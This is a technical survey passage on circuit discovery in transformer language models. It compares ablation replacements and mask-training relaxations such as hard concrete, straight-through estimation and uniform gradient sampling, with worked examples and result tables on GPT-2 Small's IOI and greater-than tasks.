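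The loss gap $\Delta$ is the expected divergence that an ablation causes, so $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$. No other replacement that is independent of the input gives a smaller gap, and the proof is short:

1. Let $R$ be any replacement, fixed or random, that is independent of the prompt $X$.
2. Knowing that $R = a$ reveals nothing about $X$, so the expected loss given $R = a$ is $g(a)$.
3. Averaging over $R$ gives $\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]$. An average of values of $g$ cannot be below its minimum, so $\Delta \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$.

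The proof covers zero and mean ablation, where $R$ has only one possible value, and resample ablation, where it has many. It does not cover interchange ablation, because its second step fails when the partner depends on the prompt. An interchanged value can carry useful information about $x$ and therefore do less damage than any constant.

Mean ablation is the best constant replacement if the model's output is linear in the part's value and the loss is squared distance. Transformers are far from linear, so Li and Janson start at the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, though this may not reach the lowest possible loss.

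### Measurements on IOI

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks separately on the IOI task. For the median component, the middle column gives the gap under optimal ablation as a share of the gap under each of the other methods. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking under interchange ablation.

| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with interchange | Mean gap |
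|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Interchange | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

For the median component, using a better constant removes about two-thirds of the importance measured by mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of that measured by zero ablation. Since the better constant also carries no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing.

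Optimal ablation has its highest rank correlation with interchange ablation, which many researchers prefer when good partners are available. But the two differ more than the median suggests. Averaged over all components, the optimal gap is 12% of the interchange gap, so interchange ablation must make some components look far more important than optimal ablation does.

### Whole circuits

A circuit test replaces most of the model at once, so misleading replacement values can distort the result in many more places. Li and Janson used their own mask-training algorithm to search for circuits under four kinds of replacement. At 1,000 edges on IOI, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under interchange ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation, and 88% lower than the best under resample ablation.

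Optimal ablation did better than mean ablation on circuits. The proof above does not guarantee this result, because optimal ablation used one fitted constant per node at every token position, whereas the means could differ by position.

Li and Janson also compared trained circuits with circuits found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best trained circuit of the same size had a divergence 29% lower than the manual circuit on IOI and 42% lower on greater-than. Under the other replacements, trained circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones had divergences 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on greater-than. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits contain the right parts and that the other replacements make them look worse than they are. Another explanation is that fitting new constants for each circuit partly compensates for a poor choice of parts, which would narrow the differences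 between circuits.

The manual IOI circuit's score also depends on smaller choices. Wang and colleagues got 87% by mean-ablating nodes at particular token positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at particular positions instead, the median score was well over 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. The score rose steadily as they averaged over more sentences.

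### Whether fitted constants help the circuit

Optimal ablation of GPT-2 Small's circuits trains roughly 19,000 numbers: 64 for each head, 768 for each MLP block, and 768 for the input. With so many trained numbers, the constants themselves might account for some of a circuit's performance on the task. Li and Janson tested this by comparing trained circuits with random ones of similar size (400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for greater-than). The table gives the KL divergence from the full model.

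| Replacement | IOI, random | IOI, trained | Greater-than, random | Greater-than, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 1.010 | 0.033 |
| Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 2.109 | 0.056 |
| Interchange | 4.264 | 0.191 | 1.785 | 0.021 |
| Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.900 | 0.029 |

Even with fitted constants, a random circuit's divergence is still 15 times that of the trained circuit on IOI and about 31 times on greater-than. The constants had only 200 batches of training here, against 10,000 in the main experiments, but a smaller check suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

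This rules out the worst case, in which the constants could make almost any set of edges perform the task. But a search that trains the mask and the constants together might still find a mechanism that exists in the model but isn't normally used. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. Their argument is not very reassuring for IOI, because GPT-2 Small has backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

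Researchers who use fitted constants should score the finished circuit on prompts not used in the fitting, and score it again with mean or interchange replacements. A circuit that works only with the constants fitted for it is weak evidence about the model. Gao and colleagues help their circuits much less. They fit a scale and a shift to the final logits after mean ablation, and say they are unsure whether this is principled.

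Optimal ablation suits mask learning better than it suits ACDC or EAP. The best replacement constants depend on which other parts are missing, so a greedy search would have to refit them for every candidate circuit, while mask learning can train them alongside the switches. Li and Janson update a constant only through edges whose switch is exactly 0, because a constant trained while blended with the part's original output may end up correcting the blend instead of replacing the part well.

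### The dispute over zero ablation

Yu and colleagues remove weights and edges by setting them to zero in DiscoGP, their mask-learning method. They call this the most stringent kind of removal and argue that patched values, including means, often retain traces of the original input. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between the normal and replaced values on each edge, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. On IOI, the average was 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for interchange ablation, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from a completely different sentence.

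Two vectors can be almost parallel and still differ in the direction that separates "Mary" from "John", so these similarities don't show that the answer leaks. Interchanging every edge gives exactly the model's output on the partner prompt, so nothing that distinguishes the original prompt from its partner affects the output. A mean is the same for every prompt and therefore carries no information about which one the model is processing. Both replacements do supply information that the prompts share, and Yu and colleagues are right that a circuit tested this way doesn't have to compute that information itself.

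Miller and colleagues show that the choice of replacement can change which edges a circuit needs. They use a two-layer transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge from the input carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The circuit needs this edge only under zero ablation, because resampling leaves the position information intact. Conmy and colleagues had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing methods that resample. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit instead, all three methods, including an edge version of subnetwork probing, recovered it perfectly.

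One of DiscoGP's main results is that ACDC's IOI circuit chose the right name only 51.6% of the time, about chance, when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. Yu and colleagues conclude that patching finds unfaithful circuits. But ACDC replaced removed parts with their values from other prompts during its search. Those values supplied everything the prompts had in common, so the circuit didn't have to compute it. The result shows that the circuit can't do the task on its own, but it may still contain the right parts for choosing between the names.

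Zero ablation is not always the strictest test. Components can also write values that count against the model's answer, and zeroing those components removes these values too. Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. On the model he studied most closely, eight components were enough to produce a prediction when he zeroed all the others at that position, but the loss of the opposing contributions may have helped. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting language models to low-resource languages, reports a clearer warning sign, a selection of heads that scored well when all the others were zeroed, even though removing that selection did much less damage than removing the circuit.

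Li and Janson point out that almost any ablation may put the model in a state it never meets, although this objection is usually raised against zero ablation, along with the complaint that zero is an arbitrary value. The values inside a network largely determine one another, so changing one while keeping the rest nearly always creates a combination that no real prompt would produce. Even an average may be a value that the part never takes. A replacement should instead be judged by how later components respond to it. Zero does poorly by this standard, because it had the largest mean gap on IOI and agreed least with interchange ablation.

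*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the same weakness in a search for IOI's backup heads. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper's own method, which ablates heads together, scored at least 0.941 with every replacement tested, so improving the search can matter more than choosing the replacement.

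The choice of replacement also seems to matter less when only a few parts are removed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing the outputs of five heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 points with means, a difference within the error margins. Zero ablation is reasonable for testing what happens when a few heads are turned off completely, as *Thinking Sparks!* does, but it is a poor default for replacing the 99% of a model outside a small circuit.

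### What a circuit's size means

Under zero ablation, a circuit's size includes the parts that provide fixed information, such as token positions or the fact that a name should come next. This may help explain why DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept every MLP block. The circuit can also be too small to describe the model fully, because the mask may leave out parts whose only effect is to oppose the answer.

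Mean ablation over the task's own prompts supplies the information that stays the same across those prompts, so the circuit needs only the parts whose values must change from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues recommend it for studying how GPT-2 chooses between the names once it is going to output a name. They recommend zero ablation for finding a circuit that also includes the decision to output a name. Averaging over pretraining text is a middle option that supplies what is common to text in general, but the circuit must still include the parts that identify the task.

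With interchange ablation, a circuit includes only the parts that carry a difference between the two prompts, so it tends to be smaller. One of Gao and colleagues' tasks is to tell whether a Python variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name changes between pairs but is the same within each pair, so interchange ablation misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. In early experiments, they found it much easier to get good scores with interchange ablation, but the circuits were unsatisfying, and they chose mean ablation.

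With resample ablation, some edges in a circuit may be there only to outweigh misleading values from the removed parts. The number of such edges depends on how much the prompts differ. The trained circuit's divergence under resampling was only 0.056 on the greater-than task, where all prompts share one template, but 1.779 on IOI, which has several templates. Resampling from general text is an even harder test, and Gao and colleagues found it much stricter than mean ablation.

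Under optimal ablation, the circuit's size is the number of parts whose changing values no set of constants can replace. Of the five, this size comes closest to measuring how much information the task needs. But if the constants have activated a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, the size is only a lower bound on what the model uses.

Interchange ablation is a good choice for training a mask when a task has well-matched prompt pairs that vary everything the circuit should explain. Many behaviours have no such pairs. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later word by one position, so the values in the two prompts no longer correspond by position. Mean or optimal ablation is more practical for these behaviours, and optimal ablation with one constant for all positions can also handle ordinary text of any length.

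## Training a yes-or-no mask by gradient descent

### An example with three parts

Suppose a network has three parts, a, b and c. It outputs 1 if c is on, or if a and b are both on, and 0 otherwise. The smallest circuit that keeps the output at 1 is {c}. The set {a, b} also works but is twice as large.

When all three parts are on, removing any one of them leaves the output at 1, so each removal has an effect of 0. The formula $1-(1-c)(1-ab)$ gives the same output and also allows parts to be partly on, but its slopes are all 0 at the full model too. Attribution therefore gives every part a score of 0 and cannot rank them. A greedy search that tests c first removes it, because a and b still produce the output, and then stops at {a, b} because it needs both.

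Now let each part be on at random, independently of the others, with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$. The output fails only if c is off and at least one of a and b is off. Adding a cost of 0.1 for each part that is on gives the quantity to minimise:

$$J = (1-p_c)(1-p_a p_b) + 0.1\,(p_a+p_b+p_c).$$

Its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_a} = 0.1 - p_b(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p_c} = 0.1 - (1-p_a p_b),$$

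and the slope for b is the one for a with the two letters exchanged. Gradient descent moves each probability in the direction that lowers $J$, stopping at 0 and 1.

If all three probabilities start at 0.5, the slope is −0.65 for c and −0.15 for a and b. All three probabilities rise at first, but $p_c$ rises more than four times as fast as the other two. Once $p_c$ passes about 0.81, a and b are needed so rarely that the penalty for keeping them outweighs their benefit. Their probabilities peak at about 0.54 and then fall to 0, so descent finds {c}, where $J = 0.1$.

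The result is different if $p_a$ and $p_b$ start at 0.9 and $p_c$ at 0.1. The slopes are now −0.71 for a and b and −0.09 for c. Both $p_a$ and $p_b$ quickly reach 1, after which c makes no difference to the output and the penalty on c pushes $p_c$ to 0. Descent gets stuck at {a, b}, where $J = 0.2$, because reaching {c} would require changing all three switches and every small step away from {a, b} increases $J$.

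Mask learning is a global search in the sense that each update takes all the parts into account together, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

Li and Janson derive the general rule behind the example. Let $L(S)$ be the loss when the network keeps the set of parts $S$, drawn at random with the current probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(S\cup\{k\}) - L(S\setminus\{k\})\big].$$

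The slope for part $k$ is the average effect of adding it to a random set of the other parts. Attribution measures this effect only with all the others on, and greedy search measures it with one particular set at each step. The average gives more weight to sets that are likely under the current probabilities, so the starting point matters.

Optimizing over probabilities can still give a definite yes-or-no mask. When the parts are drawn independently, $J$ is linear in each probability with the others held fixed, so at least one global minimum has every probability at 0 or 1, though reaching it is difficult.

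### Why the exact gradient is hard to use

A real network has no short formula for its expected loss, but one can estimate the gradient by drawing random yes-or-no masks and running the network with each. For a mask that keeps the set $S$, the estimated derivative with respect to $p_k$ is $L(S)/p_k$ if part $k$ is on and $-L(S)/(1-p_k)$ if it is off. REINFORCE, a standard method for training random choices, uses this kind of estimate.

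The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. In the three-part example with every probability at 0.5, the failure term has a slope of −0.25 for a, but a single draw gives an estimate of −2, 0 or 2, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Li and Janson tried this estimator on circuits and found it poor, because most of the variation comes from which other edges are in the draw.

Backpropagation is much more efficient, since one backward pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to every switch. But it needs switches that vary continuously, so a relaxation replaces each yes-or-no switch with a continuous or random quantity that has a usable gradient.

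The simplest relaxation makes each switch $z$ a number between 0 and 1 and trains it directly. Li and Janson warn that such switches tend to settle at intermediate values. Suppose that the loss depends on one switch as $(1-z)^2$ and that the penalty for keeping the part is $0.4z$. The total is 0.4 with the part on and 1 with it off, so the part should stay on. But the total is lowest at $z = 0.8$, where it is 0.36, so gradient descent stops there. Losses of this shape are common because the KL divergence from the full model has zero slope where every switch is 1.

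### Hard concrete

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, proposed random switches that are often exactly 0 or exactly 1. Let $u$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The switch is

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar{s} = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma, \qquad z = \min(1,\max(0,\bar{s})).$$

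Training adjusts $\log\alpha$, and a higher value makes the switch more likely to be open. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws cluster near 0 and 1. The second step stretches $s$ to the range from $\gamma$ to $\zeta$, and the third clips the result to between 0 and 1. Without the stretch, the switch would never close completely.

Louizos and colleagues set $\beta = 2/3$, $\gamma = -0.1$ and $\zeta = 1.1$. Take $\log\alpha = 0$, which favours neither end:

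- A draw of $u = 0.1$ gives $s = 0.036$, which stretches to −0.057, so $z = 0$.
- A draw of $u = 0.3$ gives $s = 0.22$ and $z = 0.16$.
- A draw of $u = 0.9$ gives $s = 0.964$, which stretches to 1.057, so $z = 1$.

The switch is exactly 0 whenever $s$ is at most 1/12. The probability of this is

$$P(z=0) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\tfrac{1}{11} - \log\alpha\right) = \sigma(-1.60-\log\alpha),$$

or about 17% at $\log\alpha = 0$. By symmetry, the switch is exactly 1 in another 17% of draws, and it is partly open in the remaining 66%. It is exactly 0 in 99% of draws once $\log\alpha$ falls to −6.2, and exactly 1 in 99% once it reaches 6.2. The probability that $z$ is not 0 changes smoothly with $\log\alpha$, so its sum over all switches can serve as an L0 penalty.

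All the randomness is in $u$, so once $u$ is drawn, $z$ is a deterministic function of $\log\alpha$ and we can backpropagate through it. This gives an unbiased estimate of the relaxed loss's gradient, but the relaxed loss includes networks with partly open switches, so it differs from the loss of a yes-or-no circuit.

The gradient is also noisy, particularly with a single draw per batch, as in Louizos and colleagues' experiments. Draws that land exactly on 0 or 1 have no slope, so they give no information about whether the part is useful. These make up a third of draws at $\log\alpha = 0$ and about 99% at $\log\alpha = -6.2$. Training may therefore take a long time to reopen a switch that it closed by mistake.

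A typical failure is that mask entries don't settle on yes or no. When Li and Janson trained hard concrete masks on GPT-2 Small's edges, many of the trained values were still around zero, between yes and no, after 10,000 batches.

The final mask can also behave differently from the masks seen in training. To get a fixed value, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $\hat{z} = \min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\log\alpha) - 0.1))$. A switch with $\log\alpha = -2.4$ is then always 0, although it was above 0 in 31% of training draws. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise this mismatch and argue that the sampling noise also slows convergence.

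Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, ran thousands of pruning experiments on a translation model and an image classifier. Hard concrete, which had worked well on smaller datasets, gave inconsistent results, and removing the weights closest to zero did as well or better. Those networks were learning their weights and masks at the same time, so the result may not carry over to masks trained on a frozen model.

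### Three ways of writing the temperature

The formula for hard concrete varies between papers. The table compares three published versions, where $\ell$ is the noise $\log u - \log(1-u)$. All percentages are for $\log\alpha = 0$ and a stretch from −0.1 to 1.1.

| Version | Inside the sigmoid | Exactly 0 | Exactly 1 | Partly open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louizos and colleagues | $(\ell + \log\alpha)\,/\,(2/3)$ | 17% | 17% | 66% |
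| Huang and colleagues, describing earlier work | $\ell + \log\alpha$ | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83% |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | $(2/3)\,\ell + \log\alpha$ | 2.7% | 2.7% | 95% |

Bhaskar and colleagues also give the temperature as 2/3, but their printed formula multiplies the noise by this number, whereas Louizos and colleagues divide by it. The printed formula is equivalent to the original with a temperature of 3/2 and a rescaled $\log\alpha$. At $\log\alpha = 0$, its draws cluster around the middle of the range instead of at the ends, as they do in the original.

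Reimplementing a method therefore requires copying the whole formula, not only the temperature. The penalty also has to match, since at $\log\alpha = 0$ the probability that a switch is not 0 is 0.83 in the original and 0.97 in Bhaskar and colleagues' version.

### Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through step

DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, uses masks that are always exactly 0 or 1 in the forward pass. It first draws a score between 0 and 1:

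$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\alpha - \log\frac{\log u_1}{\log u_2}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent uniform draws. The noise is the difference between two draws from the Gumbel distribution, which explains the name Gumbel-sigmoid, and it has the same distribution as the noise in hard concrete. The switch is then

$$z = \big[\mathbf{1}_{s>0.5} - s\big]_{\text{detach}} + s.$$

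Here $\mathbf{1}_{s>0.5}$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and "detach" means the backward pass treats the bracket as a constant. In the forward pass the two copies of $s$ cancel, which leaves 0 or 1. In the backward pass only the last term contributes to the gradient, which therefore equals the gradient of $s$. Replacing a step function's slope with a smooth function's in this way is called straight-through estimation.

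Each forward pass runs a definite circuit, with every switch either on or off. A switch is on with probability $\sigma(\log\alpha)$ at any temperature, so the temperature affects only the gradient.

One reason the gradient is biased is that backpropagation measures the slope of the loss with the switch $z$ at 0 or 1, but whether to keep the part depends on how much the loss changes between those points. If the loss drops sharply as $z$ passes 0.4 and is flat elsewhere, the slope is zero at both ends, so the gradient is zero even though turning the part on lowers the loss.

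The other is that the slope of $s$ only approximates the slope of the probability. At $\log\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, the average slope of $s$ is 1/6, while the probability of being on has a slope of 1/4. Lowering the temperature reduces this bias, but the gradient then comes from the few draws with $s$ close to 0.5, so it becomes noisier, with rare, large updates.

### A step function with a surrogate slope

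It is also possible to remove the noise altogether. Gao and colleagues give each node a trained number $\theta$ and keep the node if $\theta$ is above zero. This rule is a step function, whose true slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The backward pass therefore uses a surrogate gradient, a substitute slope taken from a sigmoid:

$$z = \begin{cases}1 & \theta>0\\ 0 & \theta\le 0\end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta} \approx k\,\sigma(k\theta)\big(1-\sigma(k\theta)\big).$$

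The constant $k$ sets how quickly the surrogate slope shrinks as $\theta$ moves away from 0. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) uses this method with $k = 1$ to find circuits for single image classes in vision transformers. The surrogate slope is then 0.25 at $\theta = 0$, 0.105 at $\theta = 2$ and 0.007 at $\theta = 5$.

The mask defines a specific circuit at every training step, and the only randomness comes from the choice of examples. The gradient is biased, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Like the straight-through gradient, it misses a part's effect when the loss is flat near mask values of both 0 and 1. It also measures each part's effect only in the current circuit.

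This makes the starting values important. In the three-part example, when all three switches start on, the output's slopes are all zero, so at first only the sparsity penalty lowers the switches, and it lowers them together. If c started lowest, it turns off first, a and b become necessary, and training ends at {a, b}. If a or b turns off first, c becomes necessary and training ends at {c}. With random starting values, about a third of runs would find the larger circuit. Greedy search depends on the order of its tests in the same way, but a trained switch can turn back on if later slopes raise its value.

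Repeated runs can differ in practice too. Zhang's model has 74,160 nodes, and identical runs differed on about 3% of them, or roughly 2,200. A typical circuit in the model has about 11,000 nodes, so it is uncertain whether any particular node belongs to it.

A switch can also get stuck when $\theta$ drifts far from zero, because the surrogate slope there is tiny. Gao and colleagues limit this by clipping every $\theta$ to the range −1 to 1 after each update. Their method still leaves some nodes in the circuit with almost no effect on the task, and it needs extensive tuning.

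### An annealed sigmoid

Continuous sparsification, introduced by Savarese, Silva and Maire, in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, starts with soft switches and gradually hardens them:

$$z = \sigma(k\theta), \qquad k(t) = k_T^{\,t/T}.$$

The sharpness $k$ grows from 1 to its final value $k_T$ over $T$ training steps. With $k_T = 200$, a switch whose $\theta$ stays at 0.05 is 0.51 open at the start, 0.67 halfway through and 0.99995 at the end. At $\theta = -0.05$ the values are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.00005. Replacing the sigmoid with a step function at the end therefore barely changes these switches.

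There is no sampling noise, and the gradient is exact for the loss at the current sharpness. Early in training, however, that loss is computed with every switch only partly on, and a part that helps when half on may be useless or harmful when fully on.

As the sigmoid hardens, its slope disappears except near $\theta = 0$. For the switch at $\theta = 0.05$, the slope rises from 0.25 at the start to 3.1 halfway through, then drops to 0.009 at the end. Decisions are therefore effectively frozen late in training, whether right or wrong. Savarese and colleagues run several rounds, resetting $k$ to 1 at the start of each so that more parts can close.

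They also found that the starting value of $\theta$ strongly affected how many parts remained, while the penalty needed little tuning. The method does not directly set the final size, so reaching a particular size can take several runs.

Savarese and colleagues designed the method for pruning weights. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies it to circuits of autoencoder latents and suggests that it beats attribution because it accounts for how latents work together. The researchers trained ten masks with different penalty strengths, and the latents in the smaller circuits were nearly always in the larger ones too. This shows that the circuits are stable when the penalty changes, but they might still depend on the starting values, since a search that always starts from the same place can repeatedly find the same local solution.

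### A deterministic gate with a separate count

Huang and colleagues' 2026 method, Deterministic Differentiable Pruning (DDP), also avoids random switches. It uses the same trained number $\theta$ in two different ways. The forward pass multiplies the part's output by

$$z = \max(0,\theta),$$

so a switch can close completely or take any positive value. The sparsity penalty uses a separate score between 0 and 1:

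$$r = \min\!\Big(1,\max\!\big(0,\;1.2\,\sigma\big(2.4\,(\theta-\mu)/\mu\big)-0.1\big)\Big).$$

This score is 0 at $\theta = 0$ and reaches 1 at $\theta = 2\mu$. During training, $\mu$ falls from 0.5 to nearly 0. A switch at $\theta = 0.1$ therefore counts as about 0.05 of a part at the start, but as a whole part once $\mu$ reaches 0.05. An extra term penalises intermediate scores, which pushes them towards 0 or 1.

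The forward pass has no random draws, so the network doesn't change from one pass to the next. The bias comes from the count, which at first penalizes weak parts too little, and from straight-through gradients where the formulas clip their values. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method ends with exactly the required number of parts at a point where small changes no longer help. That point can still be a local solution like {a, b}.

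DDP was built for compressing models, and Huang and colleagues report losing as little as 1% of performance when removing 20% of the prunable structure. Circuits usually leave out far more than that. DDP also lets a surviving switch exceed 1, which makes that part stronger than it was in the original model. This is useful in compression because the final model can absorb the extra factor into its weights. But a circuit is supposed to be a subset of the original model, and a part running at 1.3 times its normal strength is not quite the same part. With interchange ablation, a switch of 1.3 would push the value past the clean one, away from the corrupted one. An adaptation of DDP to circuits should therefore cap the switches at 1 and test the circuit with every remaining switch set to exactly 1.

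### Uniform gradient sampling

Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling returns to random switches but chooses them to estimate the average effect derived above. It relies on a basic fact of calculus. If $L(z)$ is the loss as a function of one switch, with the others held fixed, then

$$L(1)-L(0) = \int_0^1 L'(z)\,dz = \mathbb{E}_{U}\big[L'(U)\big],$$

where $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The average slope over all degrees of opening is exactly the effect of switching the part from off to on. This removes the blind spot of methods that measure slopes only at the ends: if the loss drops as the switch passes 0.4, some draws land on the drop.

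Let $p$ be the current probability that an edge belongs to the circuit, and let $w = p(1-p)$. For each prompt, the method draws the edge's switch as follows:

- with probability $w$, a uniform random number between 0 and 1;
- with probability $p - w/2$, exactly 1;
- with probability $1 - p - w/2$, exactly 0.

An edge with $p = 0.5$ is partly on in 25% of draws, fully on in 37.5% and fully off in 37.5%. To update the edge, the method averages the slopes from only the draws where it was partly on, then adds the slope of the penalty.

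The estimate would be unbiased if only one edge at a time were partly open, but that would require separate passes for every edge. The method therefore partly opens many edges at once, on the assumption that they interfere little with one another. This assumption is riskiest at the start of training, when the most edges are partly open. Li and Janson start every edge at $p = 0.73$, so about 6,400 of the 32,491 edges in their version of GPT-2 Small are partly open in each pass at first. As the probabilities approach 0 and 1, fewer edges are partly open and this source of bias shrinks.

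The choice of $w$ is a tradeoff, because opening an edge more often gives a steadier estimate of its own effect but disturbs the estimates for the others. Li and Janson show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the standard deviation of the edge's slope. They left out the standard deviation because including it didn't improve their results.

Sampling noise remains, and batches provide little new information about nearly settled edges. Each batch has 60 draws, typically five prompts with 12 random masks each. An edge with $p = 0.99$ is partly open in only 1% of draws, so more than half of all batches provide no information about its effect on the task. An early mistake can therefore persist, as it can with hard concrete. Li and Janson give all edges the same starting value because random starting values left the final circuit too close to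 where it began.

Li and Janson found that uniform gradient sampling gave a lower KL divergence than hard concrete on IOI and greater-than at any given circuit size, whichever replacement they used for the removed parts. With uniform gradient sampling, all but a few switches ended clearly on or off. They suggest that hard concrete works for a similar reason, because its partly open draws give a rough estimate of each part's average effect. If they are right, noise helps by testing each part alongside many different sets of the others, which the deterministic methods don't do.

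That makes uniform gradient sampling a good first choice for edge masks on a model like GPT-2 Small, though the evidence comes from its inventors' tests on two tasks. With any method, it is worth training several masks from different starting values. If two runs reach similar losses but keep largely different parts, the model may have redundant mechanisms like {c} and {a, b}, and neither mask alone fully explains the behaviour.

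## Setting the loss, the sparsity pressure and the final cut

Gradient descent trains the mask using a loss that measures how well the behaviour survives and a sparsity pressure that limits how many parts remain. After training, the researcher must turn the mask values into a definite list of parts.

### What each loss overlooks

Suppose the full model completes the Mary and John sentence with the probabilities in the first row below, and three circuits give those in the other rows. The numbers are invented, and the probabilities of the other words stay in the same proportion to one another in every row.

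| Output | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | KL from the model | Cross-entropy on "Mary" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.36 | 3.56 |
| Circuit A | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.39 | 2.83 |
| Circuit B | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 1.05 | 3.56 |
| Circuit C | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 6.88 |

KL divergence weights each word by the probability the model gives it, so errors on unlikely words add little to the total, even for "John", the word that matters in IOI. Circuit A has only half the model's odds for the right name, yet its divergence is almost zero. KL penalizes circuit B more because it gives a lower probability to a name coming next, even though it chooses between the names exactly as the model does.

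Cross-entropy on the answer is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. It doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is spread and doesn't penalize overconfidence, so circuit C scores better than the model. If the model's own top choice is used as the answer, the circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes but doesn't have to match how uncertain the model is.

Whether training matches the model's logit difference or maximises it affects which circuit scores best. Circuit B scores perfectly if the goal is to match, but circuit C scores higher if the goal is to maximise, and that score has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues maximise the logit difference. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, their edge circuits averaged about ten times the full model's logit difference across sizes, measured from a baseline with every part corrupted.

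Yu and colleagues object to averaging raw logit differences because a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. For example, a circuit with a difference of 40 on one prompt and −0.5 on nine others would average 3.55, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's mean, but choose the wrong name on nine of the ten prompts.

KL divergence is the best default loss when the goal is to describe what the model does. Also reporting the finished circuit's accuracy and logit difference would expose a case like circuit A.

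### DiscoGP: training the remainder to fail

None of these losses can detect a second mechanism outside the circuit. DiscoGP adds a loss for that purpose. The latest account of the method is *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a retitled revision of their 2024 paper. The revision introduces the word "sheaf" for a circuit made of both edges and weights.

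Each weight and each edge has its own switch, trained with the Gumbel-sigmoid and straight-through step described above. Let $m$ be the whole mask, $1-m$ the mask with every switch reversed, $l$ the trained number behind each switch, and $\hat{y}_i$ the full model's answer to prompt $x_i$. Training minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_m(\hat{y}_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\lambda_c\sum_i\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{1-m}(y_k\mid x_i)\;+\;\lambda_s\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{weights}}\sigma(l)+\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{edges}}\sigma(l)\Big].$$

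The first term of the loss is cross-entropy on the model's own answer. The last term is the expected share of weights kept plus the expected share of edges kept.

The middle term applies to the remainder, the model without the circuit. It is lowest when the remainder gives all $K$ possible answers equal probability. With two names, the term is 0.69 per prompt at even odds and 2.31 if the remainder gives the right name 99% probability. It has the same value if the wrong name gets 99%, because a remainder that is reliably wrong still distinguishes between the names. Computing this term requires a second run of the model at every step.

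In the three-part example from the previous section, where either c alone or a and b together produce the output, {c} is no longer acceptable because a and b still work without it. The smallest sets that pass are {a, c} and {b, c}. In each, the half of the backup that is included does nothing inside the circuit. The middle term therefore adds only enough of a backup mechanism to disable it in the remainder, and may leave most of the mechanism out of the circuit. Some parts of a DiscoGP circuit may be there only because the remainder needs them to produce the output.

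After training, Yu and colleagues delete any node with no remaining weights, then search backwards from the output and delete every edge that no longer leads to it. Neither step requires further training.

### DiscoGP's results

The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2 Small, averaged over five runs, with all removed parts set to zero.

| Method | Circuit accuracy | Remainder accuracy | Weights kept | Edges kept |
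|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% | 100% | 2.45% |
| EAP | 58.3% | 55.2% | 100% | 3.48% |
| Edge masks only | 100% | 49.9% | 100% | 2.97% |
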